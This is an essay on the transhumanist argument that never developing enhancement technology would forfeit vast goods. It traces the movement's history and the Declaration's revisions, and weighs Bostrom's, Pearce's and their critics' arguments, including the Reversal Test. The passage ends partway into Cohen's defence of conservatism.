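# The argument that forgoing transformative technology forfeits utopia

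## The argument and the movement that made it

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. It took its modern form in the late 1980s and the 1990s, first in small magazines and on mailing lists and later in academic philosophy. Transhumanists thought that advanced technology could give people far longer and better lives than anyone has yet lived, and many of them concluded that a society which refused to develop it would lose something immense. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

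1. Some posthuman lives would be vastly better than any life people live now.
2. Only advanced technology can make such lives possible.
3. Missing a great good is a loss comparable to suffering a great harm.
4. Abstaining from the technology would really cause that loss, either by delaying the good or by shutting it out for ever.
5. A loss of this size outweighs the risks of building the technology.

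A posthuman is a being whose lifespan, intelligence or emotional capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) warned that the word does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. He wrote that a posthuman could be a biological person after many small enhancements, a human mind copied into a computer, or a being that was an artificial intelligence from the start. Bostrom granted that education, moral self-scrutiny and fairer institutions can achieve a good deal, but he thought they run into limits that only changes to the body and brain could remove, which is what premise 2 asserts.

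The argument also assumes that the technology is attainable, since a society gives up nothing by forgoing technology that isn't feasible. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, called this assumption the Technology Postulate, which holds that several extremely radical changes will become feasible within about seventy years, possibly much sooner. His examples included greatly extended lifespans, lifelong emotional well-being and superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He presented the postulate as a hypothesis that evidence could refute.

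### Three conclusions

People draw three different conclusions from these premises, often without noticing that they differ. The first is that delay is harmful, because until the technology arrives, people live shorter and poorer lives than they could have, and some die before they can benefit. The value lost this way is called the cost of delay. The second is that never building the technology would be a catastrophe, even if humanity survived, perhaps in comfort. This outcome is called permanent non-development. The third and most practical conclusion is that people should oppose moratoriums, which are agreed or imposed halts to research or use, with or without an end date.

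The claim about delay needs few assumptions. If a technology would improve lives, having it later is worse than having it sooner, other things being equal, though this doesn't establish how much worse. The claim about catastrophe depends on the ban being permanent, because a permanent ban would forfeit all of the benefits rather than, say, twenty years of them. The case against moratoriums needs considerably more support, because a halt might lower the chance of a disaster that would itself destroy the benefits. Someone can believe that permanent non-development would be among the worst things that could happen to humanity and still favour a ten-year halt, if ten years of safety work would make a good outcome more likely. A critic of that position would have to argue about how halts work in practice, including whether they end.

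Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a technology because people judge it too dangerous. The software designer Bill Joy urged this in 2000 for robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and the transhumanist Max More and others objected. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Such a loss need not kill anyone, so permanent non-development may qualify. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* depicts such a case. The novel is usually treated as a warning about uncontrolled technology, but Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that its society holds science back for fear of upsetting the social order, and uses none of its technology to increase human capacities.

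It is less clear whether a future without posthumans would be a loss *to anyone*. On the impersonal view, good lives add value even if the people who would live them do not yet exist and may never, so such a future lacks something even when nobody in it feels deprived. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those alive now or sure to exist. Someone who holds this view can regret that people now alive will die at eighty when they might have lived for centuries, but would not count the absence of posthumans who never come into being as a loss to anyone.

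Transhumanists also suspected that many people consider the present human lifespan and intelligence good enough because of status quo bias, a preference for the way things are merely because they are that way. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this bias distorts many moral intuitions in bioethics and proposed a way to remove it.

### From Huxley to the World Transhumanist Association

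The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane argued in *Daedalus* (1923) that science, including control over human genetics, would make people healthier, cleverer and richer. But Bertrand Russell argued in *Icarus* (1924) that unless people became kinder, more powerful technology would mostly make them better able to hurt one another.

Haldane's fellow biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO and Aldous Huxley's brother, appears to have coined the word "transhumanism". In a 1957 essay he wrote that most human beings so far had lived with misery, such as poverty, disease and overwork. He thought the species could transcend itself if it wished, as a whole and not just through an occasional remarkable individual. The original 2005 printing of *A History of Transhumanist Thought* attributes the passage to a 1927 book, but a later reprint corrects the source to *New Bottles for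 New Wine*, published in 1957.

An organised movement came a generation later. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was their term for the opposite of entropy, and *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) used it for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and ability to improve. The institute ran conferences and a mailing list, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats More's 1990 definition, under which transhumanists seek the "continuation and acceleration" of the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Acceleration was thus part of the aim from the beginning, although More added that life-promoting values should guide the process.

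The extropians leaned libertarian. One of their principles was "spontaneous order", which More later replaced with "open society". The sociologist James Hughes complained in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that people committed only to individual liberty had little to offer those who worried about the safety of new technologies or about who would get them. He wanted government to do more to regulate for safety and to spread the benefits.

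Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, and the utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted a home for transhumanists of all political views, and a more academically respectable movement that critics could not dismiss as a cult. Hughes became its secretary after a meeting in 2001. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries and depended on volunteers for all its work. It later changed its name to Humanity+.

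Its two founding documents were the FAQ and the Transhumanist Declaration. In the FAQ, Bostrom defined transhumanism as the movement that affirms the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition. He also defined it as the study of the "promises, and potential dangers" of the technologies involved and of the ethics of using them, whereas More had not mentioned danger in his 1990 definition.

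### The Declaration and its two tragedies

Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) wrote the first version of *The Transhumanist Declaration*, which various people have since revised. The twenty-two authors included More, Morrow, Pearce and Bostrom. An early draft survives in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, a message that Bostrom (1998) posted to a mailing list on 27 March, asking for comments. Point 5 of both that draft and the 2002 version describes two tragedies.

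| Version | Benefits that never arrive | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, March 1998 | Tragic if "enormous potential benefits" are lost through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" | Also tragic if intelligent life dies out through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies |
| 2002 | Tragic if "potential benefits" are lost through "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" | As in the draft |
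| March 2009 | No such clause; humanity's potential is "still mostly unrealized" | No such clause; "serious risks" include losing all that people value, and reducing existential risks is an urgent priority |

Both clauses appear in the 1998 draft and the 2002 version, though by 2002 the benefits were no longer described as "enormous" or the technophobia as "ill-motivated". The balance is slightly different in the World Transhumanist Association's French translation, *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002), where losing the benefits would be "catastrophique" and extinction "tout aussi tragique" (just as tragic).

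The authors lamented benefits lost to fear or to "unnecessary" bans, which left open that some prohibition might be necessary. Point 3 of the same versions comes closer to a policy. There they claimed that people who are generally open to new technology have a better chance of turning it to their advantage than people who try to ban it. That is a prediction about what works, hedged with "generally", and someone could reject it while agreeing that both outcomes in point 5 would be tragic.

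At least one contributor wanted firmer wording. He posted *Re: Transhumanist Principles 2.1* under the name T0Morrow (1998), and found the two-sided wording of point 5 reasonable but more like a policy stance than a principle. He also objected to the draft's statement that transhumanism is politically neutral. Given everything else in the document, he wrote, transhumanists ought to condemn a political movement that bans scientific research. Bostrom (1998) replied the next day. He kept the claim of neutrality, explaining it as support for no particular party, politician or platform, and added no condemnation of research bans. The 2002 version keeps the disclaimer about parties but drops the word "neutral".

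Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Declaration*, announced the first finished text on 8 April, twelve days after the draft. In the same message he changed his one-sentence definition of transhumanism. He had been saying that we "can and should" use technology to overcome our biological limits. He now preferred to say that technology will transform the human condition and that using rational methods to overcome those limits is "a good thing". This is a weaker moral claim, because something can be good without anyone having a duty to do it.

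The board of Humanity+ adopted a much altered text in March 2009. It dropped both sentences about tragedy and the comparison between openness and bans. It instead describes two possibilities, "wonderful and exceedingly worthwhile" enhanced conditions or the loss, drastic or subtle, of most or all of what people value. The new text adds that not all change is progress and calls for careful deliberation about how to "reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications". The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* dates the document's eight-point form to this revision, but the French text of 2002 already has an eighth point, on individual choice.

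The 2009 text may still cover the older fear of losing the benefits altogether. It calls for reducing existential risks, which under Bostrom's 2002 definition include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. A permanent ban could fall under that definition, but a temporary halt would not unless it led to something permanent. The old complaint therefore survives most easily as a concern about never building the technology, and nothing in the text replaces the broader complaint about needless prohibitions.

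### Security, progress and access

Bostrom set three basic conditions for the transhumanist project that are in tension with one another. The most fundamental is global security, which he called non-negotiable because nobody can explore posthuman life if humanity goes extinct or permanently destroys its capacity to develop further. The next is technological progress, since ageing, disease and feeble memory cannot be overcome without advanced tools. Bostrom accepted productivity growth as a rough proxy for such progress, while noting that it leaves out fair distribution, ecological diversity and the quality of human relationships.

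The remaining condition is wide access. Ideally everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman, not just a tiny elite. Bostrom took this as a reason to move quickly rather than wait until there is enough for everyone, because people who die before the technology arrives never have access to it. He supported the point with a thought experiment in which someone painlessly kills the whole human population and replaces it with the same number of similar people. This would be a terrible wrong, even though the world would look much the same afterwards, because human beings are not disposable. For the same sort of reason, Bostrom thought, creating new posthumans is no substitute for giving existing people the chance to become posthuman.

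Progress and access therefore favour speed, and security limits how much speed is acceptable. Bostrom denied that transhumanism entails technological optimism. He warned that people could misuse the technologies he hoped for, causing harm as severe as the extinction of intelligent life. He also listed subtler dangers, such as wider inequality and the slow erosion of relationships that people value but neglect. He had already included extinction in his 1998 list of radical possibilities, alongside unlimited lifespans and engineered happiness, and had called the risks "as enormous as the potential benefits" in an essay that also attacked the "ban-the-new approach" to technology. In a 2001 postscript, he wrote that his attention had moved towards obstacles and downsides, and conceded that some of the public's fear of transhumanism was legitimate.

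In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom judged it unduly optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster before humanity becomes posthuman at less than 20 per cent. He admitted that the figure was subjective, but one would not expect it from a movement that saw only the harm in waiting. He still opposed a blanket ban, and preferred to slow down harmful technologies while speeding up protective ones. He reasoned that because the possible benefits are so large, getting them at all matters more than getting them in their best possible form, so the sensible rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome. Under that rule, a delay is justified whenever it makes success sufficiently more likely, but a permanent ban counts as a failure.

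## Why posthuman life was expected to be so good

Premises 1 and 2 are that some posthuman lives would be vastly better than present ones and that only advanced technology can make them possible. Both could be true even if many posthumans were miserable. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) granted that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are. He argued only that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He set aside whether anyone could build the technology, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

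### The space of possible lives

Bostrom's most general argument for premise 1, which he published in 2005, starts from how little people know about other ways of living:

1. Human biology limits the thoughts, feelings and activities available to a person. Some animals have sonar or a magnetic sense, and the human stock of senses and emotions is unlikely to be complete either.
2. The ways of living open to humans are therefore probably a tiny part of those that the laws of physics allow.
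3. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships. People may be just as unable to understand what would matter in a posthuman life.
4. People's failure to imagine a far better kind of life is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, and there may be great values that they cannot yet grasp.

Bostrom concluded that people have a reason to develop the means of becoming posthuman, so that they can find out what such a life is like. He wrote that if Beethoven and Goethe were still alive and healthy, they might have become rigid old men who talked only about their youth, or they might have reached a maturity that nobody can now picture. He thought it was enough for his argument that no one can rule out the second possibility.

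In 2008 Bostrom restated the argument with two sets. S<sub>H</sub> contains the ways of living open to someone with present human capacities, and S<sub>P</sub> contains those open to someone with posthuman capacities. S<sub>P</sub> is far larger, and Bostrom asked why anyone should assume S<sub>H</sub> already contains all the best lives. He compared humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon, and infers that so much land probably holds great resources.

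This supports a weaker claim than premise 1. If every life open to a human were also open to a posthuman, the best life in S<sub>P</sub> would be at least as good as the best life in S<sub>H</sub>, because adding options never lowers the maximum. But it might be only slightly better, and the larger space also contains more ways to suffer. The tribe already knows what water and timber are worth, whereas nobody knows how value is distributed among lives that no one has led. It is also doubtful that S<sub>P</sub> includes everything in S<sub>H</sub>, since some human goods may depend on human limits. Moving from "may contain great value" to "does contain great value" requires evidence about which changes make lives better and a reason to think the result would be good by human standards.

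### Whether posthuman values could be human values

Someone might accept that posthumans would prize their own lives and still ask why that should matter to anyone now. Bostrom answered with a theory of value that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1989. Roughly, your values are the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thinking as clearly as you could. On this theory, you can value something that you don't currently want, or even want to want, because you have never been acquainted with it. It is still one of your values because it depends on dispositions you have today. Bostrom suggested that some posthuman goods are like this. If so, a transhumanist need not prefer posthumans to humans, because becoming posthuman may be how humans fulfil their own ideals.

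The philosopher Nicholas Agar thought Bostrom had misread Lewis, and the two argued about it in *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), an exchange of letters in the *Hastings Center Report*. Agar had objected that people don't adopt dogs' values just because dogs have a better sense of smell, so they needn't adopt those of cleverer beings either. Bostrom replied that people who examine their own values carefully will find some they could fully realise only with posthuman capacities. He said he wasn't asking anyone to defer to an arbitrary posthuman, who might be brilliant and morally corrupt.

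Agar answered that Lewis was describing the values people have now, not the ones they might acquire after a lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or a radical increase in intelligence. His example was a drunk woman who wants to drive home. If she vividly imagined doing so, she would notice the danger and stop wanting to, which shows that driving home drunk isn't one of her values. In this exercise, she imagines driving with her human limitations. A perfectly rational being might drive faultlessly when drunk, but that has no bearing on what she should want, and Agar thought that posthuman taste in music had no bearing on human musical values either.

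The disagreement is about whether a person can become acquainted with a posthuman good without first changing what they value. If following a posthuman symphony requires a new kind of brain, whoever judges it good has different dispositions from the original listener, and it isn't obvious that their judgment reflects the original listener's values. Health doesn't raise this problem, because people already know what it is like to be well. Bostrom pointed out that people still want to avoid cancer and dementia at seventy. He estimated that if lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed constant, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years. Lewis's theory therefore gives Bostrom the most secure support for familiar goods, where he hardly needs it, and the least for goods that no human can yet appreciate.

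### Health, thought and feeling, extended by degrees

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom relies mostly on familiar goods. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what a present human could reach without new technology. He discusses cognition, emotion and healthspan, which is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive.

Bostrom asked readers to imagine changing slowly. A sore knee heals, they remember names when they need them, and they notice structure in familiar music that they had never heard before. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, they play in a jazz band and work on a first novel. These changes are still within the human range, and Bostrom thought they improved the readers' lives by any reasonable standard. By their 170th birthday, they share thoughts that no unaugmented human could have and play a game that is more fun than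 anything they did in their first hundred years. The early stages are persuasive because readers recognise them. For the later ones, Bostrom simply stipulated that life was wonderful, and he acknowledged that imagination fails as the changes grow.

Bostrom's evidence was strongest for healthspan. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said that reaching that age would be worth eating carefully, exercising regularly and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. He suspected that the first question had prompted people to express culturally approved attitudes to death, while the second felt more like a real choice. In another study, of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not have accepted a shorter life in exchange for excellent health, and a further 28 per cent would have given up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom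 argued that people of ninety can judge the value of another year at ninety better than they could have at twenty.

For cognition, Bostrom again relied on the people best placed to judge. Talented musicians seem at least as eager as other people to become more musical, whereas an extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He guessed that the musicians would feel this way even in lifelong solitary confinement, where extra talent could bring neither money nor fame. If each gain in ability is worth having up to the highest level any human has reached, it would be odd for further gains to be worth nothing. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal and that the most able people may simply be those who always wanted the ability most and worked hardest for it.

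The case for enhancing emotion was harder to make, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom compared present humans to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He suggested there might be valuable emotions that the human brain cannot produce.

These considerations make premise 1 somewhat more than a bare possibility, because lives seem to improve in a certain direction with no sign of a stopping point. They don't show that a five-hundredth year of life would be as good as a fiftieth, and they give little idea of how much better a posthuman life would be. Bostrom called the argument defeasible, meaning that further information could overturn it. He also assumed, but did not predict, a posthuman society that suits its members as well as human society suits humans.

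### The letter and the abolition of suffering

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) presents the same three capacities in a fictional letter from a possible future self to a present-day human. The future self asks the reader to recall the best moment of their life, then says it is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. To reach Utopia, the letter says, people must secure life against ageing and disease, expand cognition and raise well-being. The future self urges haste in places, defining guilt in Utopia as "our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner", but elsewhere advises people to go easy on engineering paradise until they have the wisdom to do it properly. Because the letter is fiction, it adds no evidence for premise 1, but it conveys how much better Bostrom thought posthuman life could be.

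David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, focused on suffering. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk published on the website HedWeb, he argued that each person's mood fluctuates around a partly inherited set-point. He also argued that anxiety and jealousy exist because they helped human ancestors pass on their genes, and that a better environment doesn't change this underlying biology. Pearce considered three ways of changing it. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres would give constant bliss, but people using them would stop responding to their surroundings and wouldn't want to raise children. Better drugs might avoid this, though everyone would have to take them from birth. He preferred genetic changes that raise the set-point.

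Pearce answered the objection that pain is useful by arguing that behaviour depends on differences between experiences. Suppose a burn rates −8 on some scale of pleasure and a good meal +4. Adding 10 to every experience would put the burn at 2 and the meal at 14, still twelve points apart, and a person could be guided by what Pearce called gradients of well-being. As evidence that happiness need not make people passive, he cited a small minority whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are exceedingly happy nearly all the time and also energetic and productive. But they still feel pain when they touch a hot stove, so their example doesn't show that people would pull their hands away if a burn felt mildly pleasant.

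The current abstract of Pearce's manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* extends the aim to animals and describes a world in which no experience falls below "hedonic zero". Pearce compared doubts about ending mental pain to how people would have viewed banishing physical pain before anaesthetics. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* mentions a writer in an 1847 medical journal who held that pain was vital to surgery.

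Pearce's version of the argument rests instead on abolishing suffering, which he considered morally urgent in a way that maximising happiness was not. If he was right about what biotechnology could do, forgoing it would leave existing creatures in pain, which is easier to recognise as a harm than the absence of an unfamiliar joy.

### Why education and justice were not thought enough

Premise 2 is close to true by definition if a posthuman capacity is one that nobody can reach without new technology. The more substantial question is whether people could get goods of comparable value by other means. The older methods that Bostrom thought insufficient, from Plato's philosophical contemplation to the fairer society that Martin Luther King hoped for, all work with the brains and bodies people already have. A good school can teach someone to use their memory well, but it can't give them a vastly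 better one. Bostrom also wrote that curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six or seven years to life expectancy, and concluded that medicine has to tackle ageing itself.

In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom described becoming posthuman as a physical change. He therefore rejected as confused some writers' suggestion that people could become posthuman just by thinking of themselves differently.

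Pearce was more pessimistic than Bostrom about reform and about most technology. He argued that there is no evidence that eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence would make people feel much better on average than hunter-gatherers did, unless someone also altered the brain's reward system. He conceded that this was hard to prove, and relied on suicide rates and on studies suggesting that people paralysed in accidents are about as happy six months later as they were before. However, a partly inherited baseline of happiness doesn't imply a fixed limit for everyone. Height is strongly heritable, for example, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller.

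The case for premise 2 is therefore good for very long lives and for abilities that no human has. It is weaker for happiness and character. Bostrom observed that most people fall far short of the best that humans already achieve in these areas, and less poverty and better schools might close part of that gap. Someone who cares more about friendship and justice than about longevity or intense pleasure could believe that an excellent society of ordinary humans would have most of what matters. Bostrom might reply that enhanced people could enjoy friendship and justice too, and for longer, but this assumes that enhancement leaves those goods intact.

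### Agar on losing touch with what people value

Agar doubted this. He favoured moderate enhancement, up to or just beyond the best that humans can now do, and opposed radical enhancement that goes far past it. He held that experiences that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another.

*Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes some of Agar's examples from sport and chess. Haile Gebrselassie ran the 2008 Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, and spectators can roughly imagine doing what he did. If tiny robots in the blood let runners sprint for fifteen minutes or more, organisers might need a 262-mile race to challenge them, and Agar expected people to find it less interesting. Similarly, amateurs can learn from Garry Kasparov's notes on his games, but nobody can think like Deep Blue, the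 computer that beat him by examining 200 million positions a second. Agar concluded that superhuman feats have little intrinsic value for people as they are now, though he allowed that someone who became superhuman might find them thrilling.

Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this explains what interests people without showing what they ought to value. The marathon example is also shaky, since anyone who can imagine sprinting and can imagine running for hours can presumably imagine sprinting for hours. A much longer life may be just as easy to imagine. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Agar's 2014 book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, points out that computers have already raised human intellectual powers far beyond anything possible in the eighteenth century, and doubts that owning one would have made Descartes's mathematical genius less valuable. But owning a computer leaves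 a person's values largely unchanged, and Agar was also worried about changes to the person.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, thought this worry was the more important part of Agar's case. A transformative change, in Agar's sense, alters a person so much that they have good reason to evaluate their experiences and achievements differently. Someone who underwent radical enhancement might be delighted with the result only because they had stopped caring about the people and causes that mattered to them before. Bostrom expected more continuity, because someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. Bronstein (2010), in a review of Agar's *Humanity's End*, sided with Agar and remarked that few humans take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do. Her comparison is closer to the change from human to posthuman because it compares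 two species.

Blackford replied that people often choose to change their own values, for instance by having children or training as doctors, and that many of them value being open to such change. He added that wanting to escape human limits may itself be a common human value. But he thought radical enhancement differed in an important way, because a prospective doctor can watch doctors at work, while nobody has yet met a radically enhanced person. The first people to try it would therefore be embarking on a high-risk adventure. He recommended starting with moderate enhancement and pausing along the way to take stock. His advice is compatible with premise 1, but it gives people who accept the premise a reason to proceed in stages.

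### Tedium and personal identity

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearably tedious. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir and stayed forty-two for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she chooses to die. Williams thought that living for ever would be attractive only if the person who lived on was recognisably oneself and had a life that fitted one's present aims. Someone whose character stays fixed will eventually run out of things that interest them. If their character changes enough for new things to interest them, their later life may no longer fit the aims that made them want to survive.

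Blackford collects several replies. Martha Nussbaum suggested that Williams's fear of boredom might reflect his own temperament. Richard Momeyer argued that the world is too varied to exhaust, and that appetites for food and sex return however often people satisfy them. Agar also doubted that boredom was inevitable, but predicted that people who no longer aged would develop a crippling fear of accidental death. Bostrom noted that people able to live very long lives would not be obliged to do so. Williams's argument is about endless life. It does not show that five hundred years would be too long, and Premise 1 requires only that lives be much longer and better than they are now.

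Bostrom accepted that an extremely long life would require continued mental growth to avoid becoming static or repetitive. This raises the other half of Williams's dilemma, which is whether someone who has grown so much is still the person who wanted to live. Bostrom gave the example of Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man who thinks Joseph Haydn's life better than his own. Turning into Haydn might still be bad for Bloggs, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and so might cease to exist. Bostrom argued that becoming posthuman need not be like that if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, add capacities without removing old ones, and let the person keep their memories and many of their relationships.

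He also compared the change to growing up. Adults differ enormously from the infants they once were, and nobody thinks it a misfortune for a child to mature. He used this comparison against Walter Glannon, who had argued that lives of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not connect a person across that much time. Bostrom replied that, by the same reasoning, it would be undesirable for small children to grow up, since they don't plan decades ahead and won't remember much of their early years.

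The comparison works well against the claim that any great change destroys a person. It is less convincing about commitments, because an infant has none to break. Bostrom imagined a Mr Bloggs who is devoted to his wife, who strongly wants him to remain human. Bostrom agreed that becoming posthuman might be bad overall for Mr Bloggs, but regarded this as a special case. If people did not keep their identity on becoming posthuman, those alive now would not receive the benefits of the best posthuman lives. Those lives would still add value on the impersonal view, but premise 1 would lose much of its force on the person-affecting view.

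### Purpose when technology can do everything

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do in a "solved world", where technology has reached its limits and society has handled it well. Nobody would need to work, which is a familiar problem, but Bostrom thought there was a deeper one, because much of what people do in their free time also serves some further end. People exercise to get fit and study to gain knowledge. If a pill could make them fit and a machine could put the knowledge directly into their brains, the effort would lose its usual point.

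This exposes a gap in his 2008 reply to the worry that posthumans would find human challenges trivial. He had said that they could take on harder ones. That helps if posthumans are limited by their own abilities, but not if machines can do the harder things too.

*Deep Utopia* describes several kinds of value that could survive. People could still have intense pleasure and experiences of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or give themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, like a climber who refuses to take a helicopter to the summit. Some reasons for personal effort might not be artificial. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine that sings better is no substitute, and only living people can keep up certain traditions or honour certain promises. The 2020 version of *Letter from Utopia* hints at the same idea when its writer explains that Utopia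 keeps some imperfections out of respect for past wishes and commitments.

The book weakens the premise somewhat, because it is harder to claim that posthuman life would be better in every respect if others would rarely need us urgently. But premise 1 is about how good such lives would be overall, and people are often needed only because something has gone wrong. Disease gives doctors a purpose, but hardly anyone would preserve disease to give them one. If being needed is one good among many, gains in health, understanding and happiness could easily outweigh its loss. Someone who thinks a life without necessary work is hollow, however pleasant, has a reason to reject the premise.

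## Why a good that never arrives was counted as a loss

Premise 3 is that missing a great good is a loss comparable to suffering a great harm. Someone could agree that posthuman life would be wonderful and still reject this. Most people distinguish between taking something from a person and not giving it to them. If nobody develops the technology, people will still live about eighty years with ordinary human minds, as they expected to, and nobody will have taken anything from them. It seems odd to call this a catastrophe, a word people normally use for wars and famines.

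People sometimes treat a missing good as a harm. A girl whose parents never teach her to read loses nothing she had, and she may not know what she is missing. Most people would still say her parents had harmed her, because they compare her life with the one she could have had. Transhumanists wanted people to judge the human condition in the same way. They suspected that people don't because ordinary lifespans and minds are so familiar that they seem like the natural baseline.

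### The Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, turned this suspicion into a method. They began with evidence that status quo bias is common. In one study, economists asked two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, about 60 per cent preferred to keep their current service, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable one. In the other group, 58 per cent preferred to keep theirs, and under 6 per cent chose the more reliable one.

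In another experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options described how many people would live, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But 78 per cent preferred the gamble when the same options described how many would die. Bostrom and Ord concluded that people give less weight to a benefit they forgo than to an equal loss. A change that brings both will therefore tend to look worse than it is.

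Their test starts with a safe and affordable treatment that would raise average IQ from 100 to 110. A critic predicts that the overall consequences would be bad, perhaps because cleverer people would be more competitive or would invent worse weapons. Asked whether it would then be good to lower the average to 90, almost everyone says no. A critic who agrees believes that the present level is a local optimum, where a modest change in either direction would make things worse. A quantity that can vary over a wide range has few such points, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity were at one. The critic therefore has to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour it merely because it is the present one.

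Bostrom and Ord considered four explanations that a critic might give:

- **Evolution has already found the best level.** This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. But human ancestors didn't need to read or do arithmetic, large brains were costly when food was scarce, and natural selection favours reproduction rather than happiness.
- **The change would cost too much.** The United States might be right to keep its system of measurement for this reason, even if the metric system is better. But schools would have to adapt to cleverer children only once, and the benefits would be permanent.
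- **The change is too risky.** Uncertainty also includes the chance of unexpectedly good results. A tribe of early hominids deciding whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. Greater intelligence might also help people deal with pandemics and other dangers.
- **Nobody has a duty to create better people.** Existing people could benefit too, and hardly anyone would eat lead paint to become less intelligent.

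The reply about risk is the least conclusive. It shows that uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse a change, but it doesn't show that the possible gains outweigh the possible losses, and psychology can't determine whether they do.

Some people can pass the test. If everyone grew four inches taller, they would need new clothes, doorways and cars, with no obvious benefit, so a person could reasonably oppose making people either taller or shorter. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposed genetic enhancement because he valued openness to what parents cannot choose. He also seemed to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he was not treating the present amount of influence as ideal. The US President's Council on Bioethics had more trouble with the test. In a report, its members worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether lifespans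 were already too long. They then said that they wouldn't want shorter lifespans and didn't consider the present average ideal. They didn't explain this position further, and Bostrom and Ord thought that they should have.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledged in a footnote that the test is weaker when the change is very large, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. This matters for premise 3 because it might be good for people to become somewhat cleverer, but not to become as far beyond present humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

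### The poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord also devised a Double Reversal Test. Suppose a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the only water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should use it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then add more of the chemical to the water to keep their intelligence the same.

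If it would be absurd to keep the poison, the higher level of intelligence must be better, all things considered. Bostrom and Ord concluded that the therapy would have had good consequences even if there had never been any poison. A critic can't easily object by citing the burdens of transition or unknown risks, because people face much the same burdens and risks when the poison disappears and have already decided to accept them. The story can also be repeated, with a new poison and a new therapy each time, until people are far more intelligent than they are today. A critic of very large changes would have to say at what point people should start keeping the poison.

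This thought experiment comes closer to premise 3 than the simple test does, because refusing the therapy at the start and adding poison at the end leave people with the same intelligence. If one outcome is a great loss, so is the other. The acts are still very different, since only poisoning a population is an assault. Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that the distinction between doing and allowing might matter morally, and limited their argument to consequences. Someone can therefore accept that never developing the technology would be as bad as losing the same goods after having them, but deny that choosing never to develop it would be nearly as wrong as taking those goods away.

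### Cohen's reason to keep what exists

An opponent of enhancement could also answer Bostrom and Ord without claiming that the present human condition is the best one. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist and egalitarian, defended a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen thought that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not only for the amount of value it contains.

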